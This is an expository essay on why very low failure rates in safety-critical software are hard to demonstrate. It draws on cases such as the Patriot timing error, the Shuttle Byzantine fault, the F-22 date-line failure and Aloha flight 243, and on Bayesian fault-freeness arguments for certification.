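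The calculation is wrong if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. One cause, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is difficult for one team is probably difficult for the others. For example, suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, each version has a 50% chance of failing on it, and none fails on anything else. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in four million, but in this example it does so on one in 4,000.

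Testers also cannot show that software versions fail independently by watching for joint failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate about 300 times too low. Measuring the rate of joint failures, which are the ones that matter, takes as long as testing the whole system.

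Both papers allow that several versions may still be better than one. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments found a real gain in reliability, but a much smaller one than if the versions failed independently. Nobody can reliably quantify the gain at the failure rates that airliners require.

### Why software resists extrapolation

Engineers do not test a bridge under every possible load, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. If the beam bends steadily as the load increases, a few measurements are enough to plot the whole curve of bending against load. A short test with an excessive load can then replace years of waiting for a heavy load to occur. This reasoning depends on continuity: a small change in the load causes only a small change in the beam.

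Software is often discontinuous because programs make decisions by comparing exact values. Changing a single bit of input can send a program down a different path and completely change its output. For example, a program that divides by the difference between two sensor readings works when the readings are 100 and 99, or 100 and 101, but fails when both are 100. Passing tests at two points therefore gives little assurance about the points between them. The A330's program similarly handled isolated spikes and many series of spikes, but failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart.

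Littlewood and Strigini add that software fails because of particular, unobvious combinations of events, whereas a beam fails from too much of an identifiable stress. Testers may find faults by overloading a program with data, but a program that survives does not necessarily have a margin of safety at lower loads. Replacing the software with circuits would not solve the problem, because circuits that did something equally complicated could have equally subtle design faults.

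Testers cannot try every possible input. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would take 585,000 years to try them all. Many programs also respond to the order and timing of their inputs, which further multiplies the number of cases to test.

Programmers can restore some continuity by designing a program to treat many inputs demonstrably alike, so that each test covers more cases. Zhao gives the example of a calculator that ignores spaces, so a single test covers both "17+25" and "17 + 25". AI models are not guaranteed to treat equivalent inputs alike. In an experiment Zhao cites, changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model, by up to 76 percentage points.

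### The assumptions behind the figures

The test durations given so far, though long, are optimistic because they assume that trials are independent, the test profile matches real use, failures are reliably recognised, and the system stays the same.

Tests can lack independence without anyone noticing. Suppose testers simulate 4,600 emergencies to check a shutdown system, but create them in 46 batches, each containing 100 slight variations on one accident. If the program handles either all of a batch or none of it, the testers have run only 46 independent trials. At 99% confidence, 46 passes support a failure rate below about one in ten, while the testers believe they have shown one below one in 1,000.

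Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined this problem for a nuclear protection system. They found that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test if the trials are related. Their method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports more mixed results, with the assumption sometimes making almost no difference and sometimes a difference far too large to ignore. Oddly, it also found that a record without failures can justify less confidence than a record with some. A plausible reason is that a long run without failures may mean the tests keep repeating the same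 easy conditions.

A mismatch between the test profile and real use can be just as serious. Testers can reweight their results to fit the expected use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends, but this cannot make up for missing tests. If 10,000 trials produce no failures, the simple formula puts the failure rate below three in 10,000 at 95% confidence. But if only ten of those trials come from a class that makes up a tenth of real use, they are compatible with failure on 26% of the demands in that class. Those failures would affect 2.6% of all demands, more than 80 times the limit the formula gave.

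If the profile leaves out a condition, further testing only increases false confidence. A program that always fails under a condition present in one of every 10,000 real demands will pass any number of tests that lack that condition. After a billion clean trials, the formula would give a failure rate below three in a billion, but the true rate would be one in 10,000.

Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of critical software with a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its normal function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The software's makers leave the mode out of the operating records because it is not part of normal use. A customer's equipment might occasionally produce the same combination by accident, and the software would then fail despite its excellent record. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution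 as past ones, not just a similar one.

A program can also depend on conditions in its environment that nobody has recorded. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had taken care to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors jammed the signals, the program soon stopped working properly. Its earlier hours of operation, however many, were evidence only about how it behaved with the signals present.

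The third assumption is that testers notice every failure. If they miss nine out of ten, 4,603 demands with no observed failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 100, instead of one in 1,000. Crashes are easy to notice, but a slightly wrong number may go unnoticed, and one failure can hide another. Checking every answer also requires an independent way of finding the right answer, which may be as complicated as the program under test.

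Finally, test evidence applies directly only to the version tested. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 copies continuously but releases a new version every three months, each version accumulates about 2.2 million hours. If no failure occurs in that time, the evidence supports a failure rate below about one in 475,000 hours at 99% confidence. The manufacturer can count hours from earlier versions only by arguing that the changes did not affect reliability. The A320 recall shows the danger of relying on that argument. The weakness came with a new release, so years of flying with earlier ones could not have revealed it.

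Engineers disagree about these conditions. Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to treat a running program as a Bernoulli process, which is a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) replied that their examples violate the conditions for such a process. This defends the mathematics soundly but is little help to an engineer who cannot show that a real program meets the conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood had warned that developers often want to "put in the numbers" from operating records when the conditions do not hold. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown assessors that safety software met its reliability requirement.

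## The case that models leave out the conditions that cause disasters

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone to show that a critical system is safe enough. They also analyse models of it, such as equations, simulations, lists of possible faults, or the formal descriptions used in mathematical proofs. A simulation can cover thousands of years of operation in an afternoon, and a proof can cover every possible input. The argument against relying on models is that people decide what to include in them and may leave out the conditions that cause a disaster.

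### What a model omits

Any usable model is simpler than the thing it describes. This usually does no harm, but it is hard to know beforehand which details matter. Doyle, in *Virtual Engineering*, gives the example of falling paper. A model that treats the sheet as rigid may describe ordinary paper well. But tissue paper bends as it falls, and a model that leaves out bending may never reproduce its path, however its numbers are adjusted. Doyle calls such missing behaviour "unmodeled dynamics" and considers it a greater problem in general than the better-known sensitivity to starting conditions.

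Proofs can also leave out the conditions that cause a failure. A proof about the A320's flight-control program would normally depend on the computer's memory keeping whatever the program stores there. If a particle from space flips a bit in that memory, the proof is still true of the model but may not hold for the aircraft.

Gaps also appear where one team's work meets another's. Doyle points out that nobody can tell how accurately to model a component without knowing what it will be connected to. Engineers often treat wind gusts as random noise, assuming that the air moves the aircraft but the aircraft doesn't affect the air. This is reasonable at altitude but can be wrong near the ground. Specialists know such assumptions so well that they seldom write them down. When their model becomes part of a larger one, there may be no specialist around to notice that an assumption no longer holds.

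Other models are sound within limits that their users later exceed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* gives the example of the Patriot missile-defence system in the 1991 Gulf War. The designers had assumed that Patriot would run for a few hours at a time. In the war it ran for days, and its software built up a timing error that had never appeared when crews restarted the computer every few hours. On 25 February the error made a battery miss an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Scuds also differed from the six targets that Patriot had intercepted on a test range, because they broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere and corkscrewed down. By the Federation's account, Patriot missed at least 28 out of 29 Scuds.

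Specialists have not settled how far to trust models of complex systems. Sandia National Laboratories has long used statistical methods to check its physics-based models of nuclear weapons components. After a workshop there, *Complex Systems Models and Their Applications* (Tsao, Trucano and colleagues, 2016) left open whether those methods would extend to complex systems or researchers would have to invent new ones.

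### Counting configurations

Engineers have to guess which conditions matter because they cannot test them all. A system with 40 two-way settings, such as valves that are either open or shut, has 2⁴⁰ configurations, or about 1.1 trillion. At one test a second, testing every configuration would take about 35,000 years, and each additional setting would double the time.

A single untried configuration can cause a failure. The Commercial Titan 3 rocket carried two satellites on its first flight, in December 1989, and released both. On its second flight, according to NASA, it carried one and failed to release it.

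Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, studied recorded failures in a range of software, from medical devices to a web browser. Most of the failures required only one condition or two together, and none required more than six. Testers can therefore aim to cover every combination of a few settings rather than every combination of all of them. This takes far fewer tests because each test covers many small combinations at once. For example, 40 settings with two options each form 780 pairs, and nine well-chosen tests cover all four ways to set every pair.

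| Settings that must coincide | Combinations to cover | Tests that are enough | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,120 | 9 | 9 seconds |
| 3 | 79,040 | 85 | 1.5 minutes |
| 6 | 246 million | about 1,230 | 20 minutes |
| All 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |

This technique, called combinatorial testing, makes a system with a trillion configurations much easier to test. But it relies on records of failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed, and those records seldom include failures that need many conditions to coincide. If a failure requires 20 of the 40 settings to take particular values, it occurs in about one configuration in a million, and 1,230 tests would have roughly a 0.1% chance of triggering it.

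The technique also covers only the settings and values that testers have listed. A tester of the A330's program might have listed the interval between false spikes as "short" or "long", covered every combination of six settings, and still never tried 1.2 seconds. Patriot's timing error depended on how long the computer had been running, which few people would think of as a setting.

Analysts who use simulations to find the worst case face the same explosion of combinations. Doyle notes that a modest number of random runs is enough to estimate a system's average behaviour, however many uncertain quantities it has. Finding the worst case may require searching every combination. Trying ten values of each of n quantities takes 10ⁿ runs. At a million runs a second, that is one second for six quantities, 12 days for 12 and 32 years for 15, and ten values may still be too few to include the worst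 one. Shortcuts exist when the system responds in simple proportion to each quantity. According to Doyle, mathematicians have shown that exponential growth is in a certain sense unavoidable for the general problem.

### Failures that designers think impossible

In practice, engineers leave out conditions they consider impossible. Driscoll, an engineer at the aerospace company Honeywell, argues in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that they are in a poor position to judge what is impossible. Driscoll extends Murphy's law to say that if anything *can't* go wrong, it will go wrong anyway.

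He estimates that a designer 20 years into a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, almost none of it where the systems operate. A designer who has never seen a particular failure in that time can conclude with 99% confidence only that it happens less than once in about 1,100 hours, while the requirement may be less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 6,000 airliners accumulates 5,000 flight hours about every two hours.

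Designers can also learn from physics and from other people's experience, but Driscoll thinks little of that experience reaches them. About 90% of failures in the field are transient, and the manufacturer never sees the affected units because they work when retested. Engineers rarely publish accounts of a single odd failure, and repair staff, who see far more failures than designers do, hardly ever write about them.

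Driscoll also explains that the surprises tend to come from the ways engineers cope with complexity. They divide a system into layers, so that a programmer thinks about instructions and not voltages, and they divide the work among specialists in, say, power supplies, radio and software. A failure can begin in a layer that the designer never looks at, or in the gap between two specialities.

His main example occurred on 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for the Space Shuttle mission STS-124. The Shuttle had four control computers that checked one another's results, so that the majority could overrule a faulty one. At 12:12 GMT one computer disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the rest, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed with each other. But all four computers and the links between them were working properly.

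The fault was in a separate box that sent messages to all four computers over a shared cable. A diode, which lets current flow in only one direction, had cracked right through. The narrow gap between the two pieces made them act as a capacitor, which takes time to charge, so the signal in each message started weak and grew instead of reaching full strength immediately.

A digital receiver reads a voltage above a threshold as 1 and a voltage below it as 0. The threshold differs slightly between receivers, depending on manufacture, temperature and power supply, and the signal loses some strength along the cable. The first bits of each message were so weak that some computers detected them and others did not. Four healthy computers therefore received different versions of the same message and reached different conclusions. The box repeated the bad messages 25 times a second.

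Engineers call this a *Byzantine fault*, a fault that shows different symptoms to different observers. Adding more computers would not have helped, because voting works only if the healthy computers receive the same information. In failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method, engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences. Driscoll suggests that few such lists include a diode turning into a capacitor.

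Better use of existing knowledge could have prevented the Shuttle failure, even though nobody had listed a cracked diode as a possible cause. Computer scientists had described Byzantine faults in 1982, and designers can protect a system against all of them without foreseeing each physical cause. The Shuttle had also had such faults before. More than 25 years earlier, a technician had fitted the wrong resistor in a laboratory, and the four computers had disagreed two against two.

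In another of Driscoll's cases, a software system contained three routines, A, B and C. Testers had tried A and C with every possible combination of inputs and internal states, so the testing seemed complete. After a trivial change to A, B began to malfunction, and the cause was C.

C used a library to change single bits in 16-bit words of memory. C's programmer numbered the bits from 0 to 15, but the compiler, which translated C into machine instructions, subtracted 1 from every bit number because its author counted from 1. A request for bit 0 became one for bit −1, which the machine treated as bit 65,535, about 4,095 words further on in memory. That location had been in an unused part of B, but the change to A shifted B's position, and C began to overwrite one of B's instructions. C had probably passed its tests because it wrote and read the bit in the same wrong place.

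Driscoll's cases show that such failures happen, but they cannot show how often, because he chose them for their strangeness. He also simplified some and altered details to protect the people involved.

### The F-22 at the date line

On 10 February 2007 six F-22s, then the US Air Force's newest fighters, left Hawaii for Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. When they reached the International Date Line, they lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications. Don Sheppard, a retired general, told CNN two weeks later that the pilots had also lost their attitude reference, which shows whether an aircraft is level (transcript reprinted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*). They could not reset the systems, so they followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. The weather was good, and Sheppard thought they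 could have been in serious trouble in bad weather. According to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), engineers found the problem within hours, and the Air Force began fixing roughly 87 aircraft.

In Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007), Thomas Christie, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, recalled that the F-22 was tested extensively at bases in California and Nevada in the late 1990s, but said that with such complex software it was "almost impossible to thoroughly test everything". The squadron was based in Virginia, and Johnson mentions in *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007) that it had recently deployed to Alaska. All these places have western longitudes, so even years of flying there would have given no evidence about crossing into eastern ones.

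The crossing is awkward for software because the longitude jumps from 180° west to 180° east. If a program stores western longitudes as negative numbers, an aircraft that moves about two kilometres across the line goes from −179.99° to +179.99°. If the program then subtracts one number from the other, it will calculate that the aircraft has travelled almost all the way round the world.

Accounts of the cause differ. *Time* reported that the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code had no instructions for the date line. *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More* (Burnett and Cobbs, 2007) reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said the location was a coincidence. That is hard to believe, because six aircraft failed together at the line.

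*F-22 Navigation Glitch*, by the blogger DingerX (2007), gives a more detailed explanation. It reproduces an unverified document that purports to be an Air Force memo written two days after the incident. According to the memo, the fault was in the navigation unit's software, at the change between western and eastern longitude. Earlier laboratory tests had included flights over the date line and the poles and had found no problem, but most of them used simulated signals in place of the unit. Engineers reproduced the failure only when they installed the real unit with its software.

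If the memo is genuine, the testers had thought of the right condition but tried it on a model that lacked the fault. According to the memo, both navigation units in each aircraft failed, so the spare gave no protection against this common-cause failure. Flying back across the line did not restore the systems, which recovered only after the pilots had landed and shut everything down.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

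Engineers could have found the F-22's fault by testing the real navigation unit. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010), a sociologist of technology, argues that in some accidents engineers could not have known which test to run because the accepted theory was wrong. His main example comes from a Boeing 737.

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243 was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot section of its fuselage tore away, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. The pilots landed safely, but the accident killed a flight attendant and injured 65 other people.

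The cause was metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated stress. An airliner's fuselage stretches slightly each time the cabin is pressurised, so engineers measured its fatigue life in pressure cycles, roughly one per flight. They expected cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Boeing also divided the skin into ten-inch panels with reinforcing strips between them. If a panel tore, the strips would turn the crack aside and a small flap would open, releasing the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long.

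Boeing tested both beliefs. Engineers pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's intended life, and found no major cracks. To test the strips, they had to decide what the worst tear would look like. They believed a broken engine blade would cause it, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as expected.

The aircraft differed from the test fuselage in ways that the theory treated as unimportant. It was 19 years old and had always made short flights in warm, salty air. The glue between its metal sheets had bonded poorly, so salt water got in, corroded the metal and put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed beside many rivets in the same row, then quickly joined into a crack too long for the strips to stop. Engineers knew about such small cracks but thought none could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between inspections.

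The accident shows a limit of accelerated testing, which works well for a beam under a simple load. Boeing could fit two lifetimes of pressure cycles into one test, but not 19 years of corrosion. The test with the blades could not correct the theory, because the engineers had used the theory to decide what to test.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a false belief that engineers had good reasons to hold. He contrasts it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small, familiar faults combine in ways nobody could foresee. Epistemic accidents are likely to recur, because every aircraft of the same design depends on the same mistaken belief. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up within four months because nobody understood how stress concentrated at the corners of their square windows. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative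 designs, and thinks they teach engineers more than normal accidents do.

Others put more of the blame on people. The US accident investigators called the airline's maintenance programme deficient, and the industry already knew that poor bonding caused cracks in some early 737s. Downer notes that the airline said it had complied with all the regulator's orders, and argues that the signs stood out only in hindsight. He concedes that the case illustrates his argument more than it proves it, but he thinks the argument would hold without it, because if even careful engineering knowledge can be wrong, some accidents will result from the mistakes. This is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish how often such accidents will happen.

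Even a small chance that a theory is wrong can outweigh the risk calculated from it. Suppose engineers calculate that a part has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a flight. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 that their theory is wrong, in which case the part fails once in 10,000 flights. The overall chance of failure is then about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than calculated, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the theory is wrong.

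### Accidents in which every component works

Leveson (2011), an engineer at MIT, draws attention in *Engineering a Safer World* to accidents in which, unlike the Aloha accident, no component breaks. She gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on Mars. During the descent, its landing legs produced some stray signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The software's designers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the program shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications.

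Leveson calls this a "component interaction accident" and thinks such accidents are becoming more common as systems become too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Verifying each part would not have saved the lander, because the mistake was in the requirements. Her distinction matters in practice because many safety analyses begin by listing the ways parts can break, though one could argue that a wrong requirement is just another fault and that she has only relabelled the problem.

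She also argues that making a system more reliable does not always make it safer. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so it may do more damage when it bursts. A chemical plant can produce its chemicals reliably while poisoning its neighbours.

Leveson's criticism extends to *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts set out the chains of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each event and combine the probabilities. She objects that analysts often treat events as independent when they have a common cause. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984, several safety systems were out of operation at once, including the refrigeration unit, the vent scrubber and the flare tower. An analyst who multiplied the separate probabilities of these outages would probably have dismissed the combination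 as too unlikely. Leveson attributes the outages to decisions by engineers and managers that affected all the systems.

The calculation can leave out design errors altogether. In one Air Force system, an operator could open a relief valve if the pressure rose too high, and a backup if the first valve stuck. One day the operator gave the command to open the first valve, and the indicator lights seemed to show that it was open, so he left the backup alone. But the lights showed only that power had reached the valve, which had stayed shut, and the system exploded.

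An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. If each stuck independently once in 1,000 uses, for example, both would stick once in a million. But with the misleading lights, the operator would never know to open the backup, so a single stuck valve was enough, and the true risk would have been one in 1,000. Leveson points out that if the analysts had known about the wiring, the sensible response would have been to correct it rather than give it a probability.

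This advice applies only to errors that somebody has found. Managers still have to decide whether to operate a system that may contain others, and if they reject numerical estimates they need some other basis for deciding. Defenders of risk assessment also answer that good analysts do account for common causes. Leveson recommends a different method, in which analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances and work out how the system might give them. She reports that this method is cheaper and more effective than the older techniques. It should help with cases like the lander, where shutting down the engines too early is an obvious danger, but it too depends on people thinking of the right circumstances.

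Engineers have fewer conditions to anticipate in a simpler system. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) credits conservative engineering and the avoidance of needlessly complex software in critical functions with helping to prevent a nuclear catastrophe in the past. Simplicity also makes testing easier. If engineers can reduce 40 two-way settings to ten, only 1,024 configurations remain, and testers can try them all in 17 minutes at one per second.

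## The case that rare failures can be bounded before use

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that a short test without failures adds little confidence in a very reliable system, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence. Defenders of current practice agree, but say engineers have plenty of other evidence. By the time an airliner's software first flies, reviewers have checked its requirements, design and code against one another, analysts have worked through what happens if parts break, and the developers can draw on years of experience with similar systems. It is hard to decide how much confidence this evidence justifies, because a design review does not produce a failure rate.

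### The chance that no fault exists

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose a way to put a numerical bound on rare software failures before use. DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, requires developers to meet 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for the least critical level the paper discusses. Much of this work is examining documents and code, and reviewers do not expect it to reveal faults, since a fault found so late would cast doubt on the whole development. It is therefore unclear how the extra objectives make a failure less likely. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the objectives increase confidence that the software contains no faults that could cause a serious failure.

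Call this confidence q, and let f be the chance that the software fails on any one flight if it does contain such a fault. The chance of completing n independent flights without a failure is then

S(n) = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The first term covers software with no fault, which survives any number of flights. The second covers faulty software that happens not to fail. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so S(n) never falls below q.

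Suppose the probability q that the software has no fault is 90%, and that faulty software would fail once in 10,000 flights on average. The chance of no failure is then 99% over 1,000 flights, 94% over 10,000 and 90% over 100,000, and it stays at 90% even over 100 million. If engineers were sure that the software had a fault of this kind, the chance of no failure over 100,000 flights would be only 1 in 22,000.

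Regulators ask that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults would meet this requirement by itself, although no feasible test could show the equivalent failure rate. They add that a failure rate changes with the operational profile, while software with no relevant fault is safe for every customer who makes the same range of demands on it.

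Whether software can be called free of faults depends on which faults count as relevant. For example, an assessor could have been right to call the A330's software free of *catastrophic* faults, despite the dive on flight 72.

### From test flights to a full fleet

A q of 90% still leaves a 10% chance of a fault, and passengers would want some assurance that a faulty aircraft would not fail on, say, one flight in 100. Failure-free operation can provide it. After r flights without a failure, the chance of another n is

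S(n | r) = [q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ʳ].

Nobody knows f, but Strigini and Povyakalo found a method that doesn't require it. If f were very large, the software would probably have failed already, and if f were very small, it would probably survive the next n flights too. The worst value lies in between, and assessors can calculate it. The table uses this method to find the lowest chance of a failure-free next period for any value of f.

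| Length of next period, compared with the record so far | q = 50% | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Twice as long | 75.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Ten times as long | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 times as long | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, while Rushby and colleagues note that the A320 family had already made more than 62 million. The tests therefore add almost nothing to a prediction over a whole fleet's lifetime. But only a few aircraft enter service at first. If they make 2,000 flights in the first six months and q is 90%, the chance that none of those flights has a failure is at least 96%. If none does, there are then 3,000 failure-free flights, which support the same prediction for 6,000 flights by a larger fleet in the next six months. After ten such steps, the total would be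 59 million. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping" and consider it the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in commercial aviation.

Judged from the start, the chance of getting through all ten periods is still at least 90%, even though multiplying 96% by itself ten times gives only 66%. That multiplication combines worst cases that each assume a different value of f, and the software can have only one.

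The worst-case calculation also shows that some assumptions are less cautious than they look. Suppose q is 50% and an assessor treats every f from 0 to 1 as equally likely if there is a fault. This seems pessimistic, because a faulty program would then fail on half its flights on average. But after 1,000 clean flights, the assessor would put the chance of another 1,000 at 99.95%, compared with 82.8% in the worst case. Under the assessor's assumption, a fault would probably have caused a failure early on, so even a short clean record seems to rule one out. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, similarly stress that a belief can be conservative for one prediction and not for another.

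When tests may be correlated, a longer run of tests without failure can reduce confidence in the software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives a reactor protection example in which this does not happen if the assessor starts out 70% confident that the system has no faults.

A single failure invalidates the argument, because it reduces the probability that the software is fault-free to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic. Engineers would normally withdraw the product and repair it, and the repaired version would need a new assessment.

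Early passengers still bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues argue that such bootstrapping is inevitable for driverless cars and offer a method for limiting the risk. Developers also need detailed records from each period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger. If its log shows only that it failed, and not which way, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.

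### Where q comes from

Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met all seven objectives in one part of DO-178C would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. Another option is to count the systems that have been in service without such a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest combining the number of faults expected before verification with the share that verification usually catches. If a team's programs typically contain two serious faults before verification, and verification catches 95% of them, an average of 0.1 faults remain. If faults arise independently, the chance that none remains is about 90%.

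All these sources are weak. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes. An expert in critical software sees few products and may never learn which of them had a hidden fault. Even a long record is inconclusive, since an old product may contain a fault that has not yet caused a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a developer's record requires 98 successes in a row to justify a q of 99%.

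Strigini and Povyakalo allow for hidden faults by claiming only that earlier products had a very low failure rate, not a rate of zero. This weakens the lower bound on the chance of operating without failure, especially over many flights. If an assessor is 90% confident that a new product's failure rate is at most one in 100 million flights, its chance of surviving a million flights is at least 89%, but the lower bound for 100 million flights is only 33%. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that the necessary evidence about development methods "is not widely available", and expect the approach to be most useful at first to companies that collect such data about their own products.

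A high q may also be no evidence that the requirements are sound. Strigini and Povyakalo count any violation of safety in actual use as a failure, but a subcontractor might count only departures from the written specification. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, call requirements the weak link in airborne software. They cite an A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. The software did what the requirement specified, so a subcontractor could correctly have called it fault-free.

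### The dispute over failure rates for software

Daniels and Tudor object more broadly to giving software a failure rate, and DO-178C does not allow developers to infer one from the level of checking they have completed. One of their examples is a program whose counter overflows on its 65,536th run. It works 65,535 times and then fails, so its chance of failure is not constant. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without trouble and fail the next day. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each shows that one copy can run for two hours.

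Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake, because the testers failed to sample the dates on which the program would run. They accept that the simple model of independent trials is often unsuitable, but say that statisticians have developed more general ones. The simple model suits a reactor's shutdown system, where demands may come a year apart and one is unlikely to influence the next. Testing eventually showed that the shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British reactor, met its target of failing on no more than one demand in 1,000.

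This reply is convincing for modest targets. It is less convincing for dates and counters that nobody thought to vary, because testers can sample a condition properly only after they recognise it as a condition. The two sides largely agree that no statistical test can confirm the most demanding targets in advance.

Daniels and Tudor base their case on nearly 30 years of airline service under DO-178C and its predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument presented without the statistics to support it. To complete it, someone would have to show that most of the systems achieved the required safety because they followed the standard. The result would be a probability that the next system will also achieve the required safety, which is close to what Rushby and colleagues call q.

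Estimating software reliability also helps engineers decide what to improve. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a system that fails if a mechanical part fails, or if both the software and its mechanical backup fail. The part fails once in 100,000 uses and the backup once in 100. Engineers without a figure for the software often enter an absurdly low one, such as one in 10³¹, and conclude that they should improve the mechanical part. But if they can justify only one failure in 100 for the software, it and its backup will fail together once in 10,000 uses, assuming independence, which is ten times as often as the part fails. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would have prevented the mistake.

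Testing every possible input avoids the statistical problem, and this is sometimes feasible for small programs. Ashmore's team built a test system that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. He calculates that a 32-core computer could test all of the about 134 million input combinations for a program with three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags in under a day. If the program passes every test and keeps no memory of earlier inputs, it meets its requirements, although the requirements may be wrong.

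### Simulating the dangerous cases

For larger systems, engineers can run simulated trials much faster than real ones, but rare failures are as infrequent in a faithful simulator as in the real world. Engineers can get around this with importance sampling, the reweighting technique described earlier. If condition x makes up a share P(x) of real use and a share G(x) of the simulated trials, each trial under that condition gets a weight of P(x)/G(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials, divided by the total number of trials.

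If an automatic landing system meets severe gusts on one landing in 10,000 and fails on 2% of those landings, its failure rate is two per million. Engineers who simulate 10,000 ordinary landings have a 98% chance of seeing no failure. If they instead put severe gusts into half of the landings, they will see about 100 failures in the 5,000 gusty landings. To correct for the extra gusts, they weight each failure by the real frequency of gusts divided by the simulated frequency, which is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 1/5,000 ÷ 10,000, or two per million. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million landings to produce as many failures.

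Engineers who do not know which conditions cause failures can use adaptive methods, which search broadly at first and then concentrate on the conditions that came closest to failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that one such method gave accurate results for failure probabilities between one in 100 and one in 100,000. Researchers have applied importance sampling to driverless cars and aircraft collision avoidance, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

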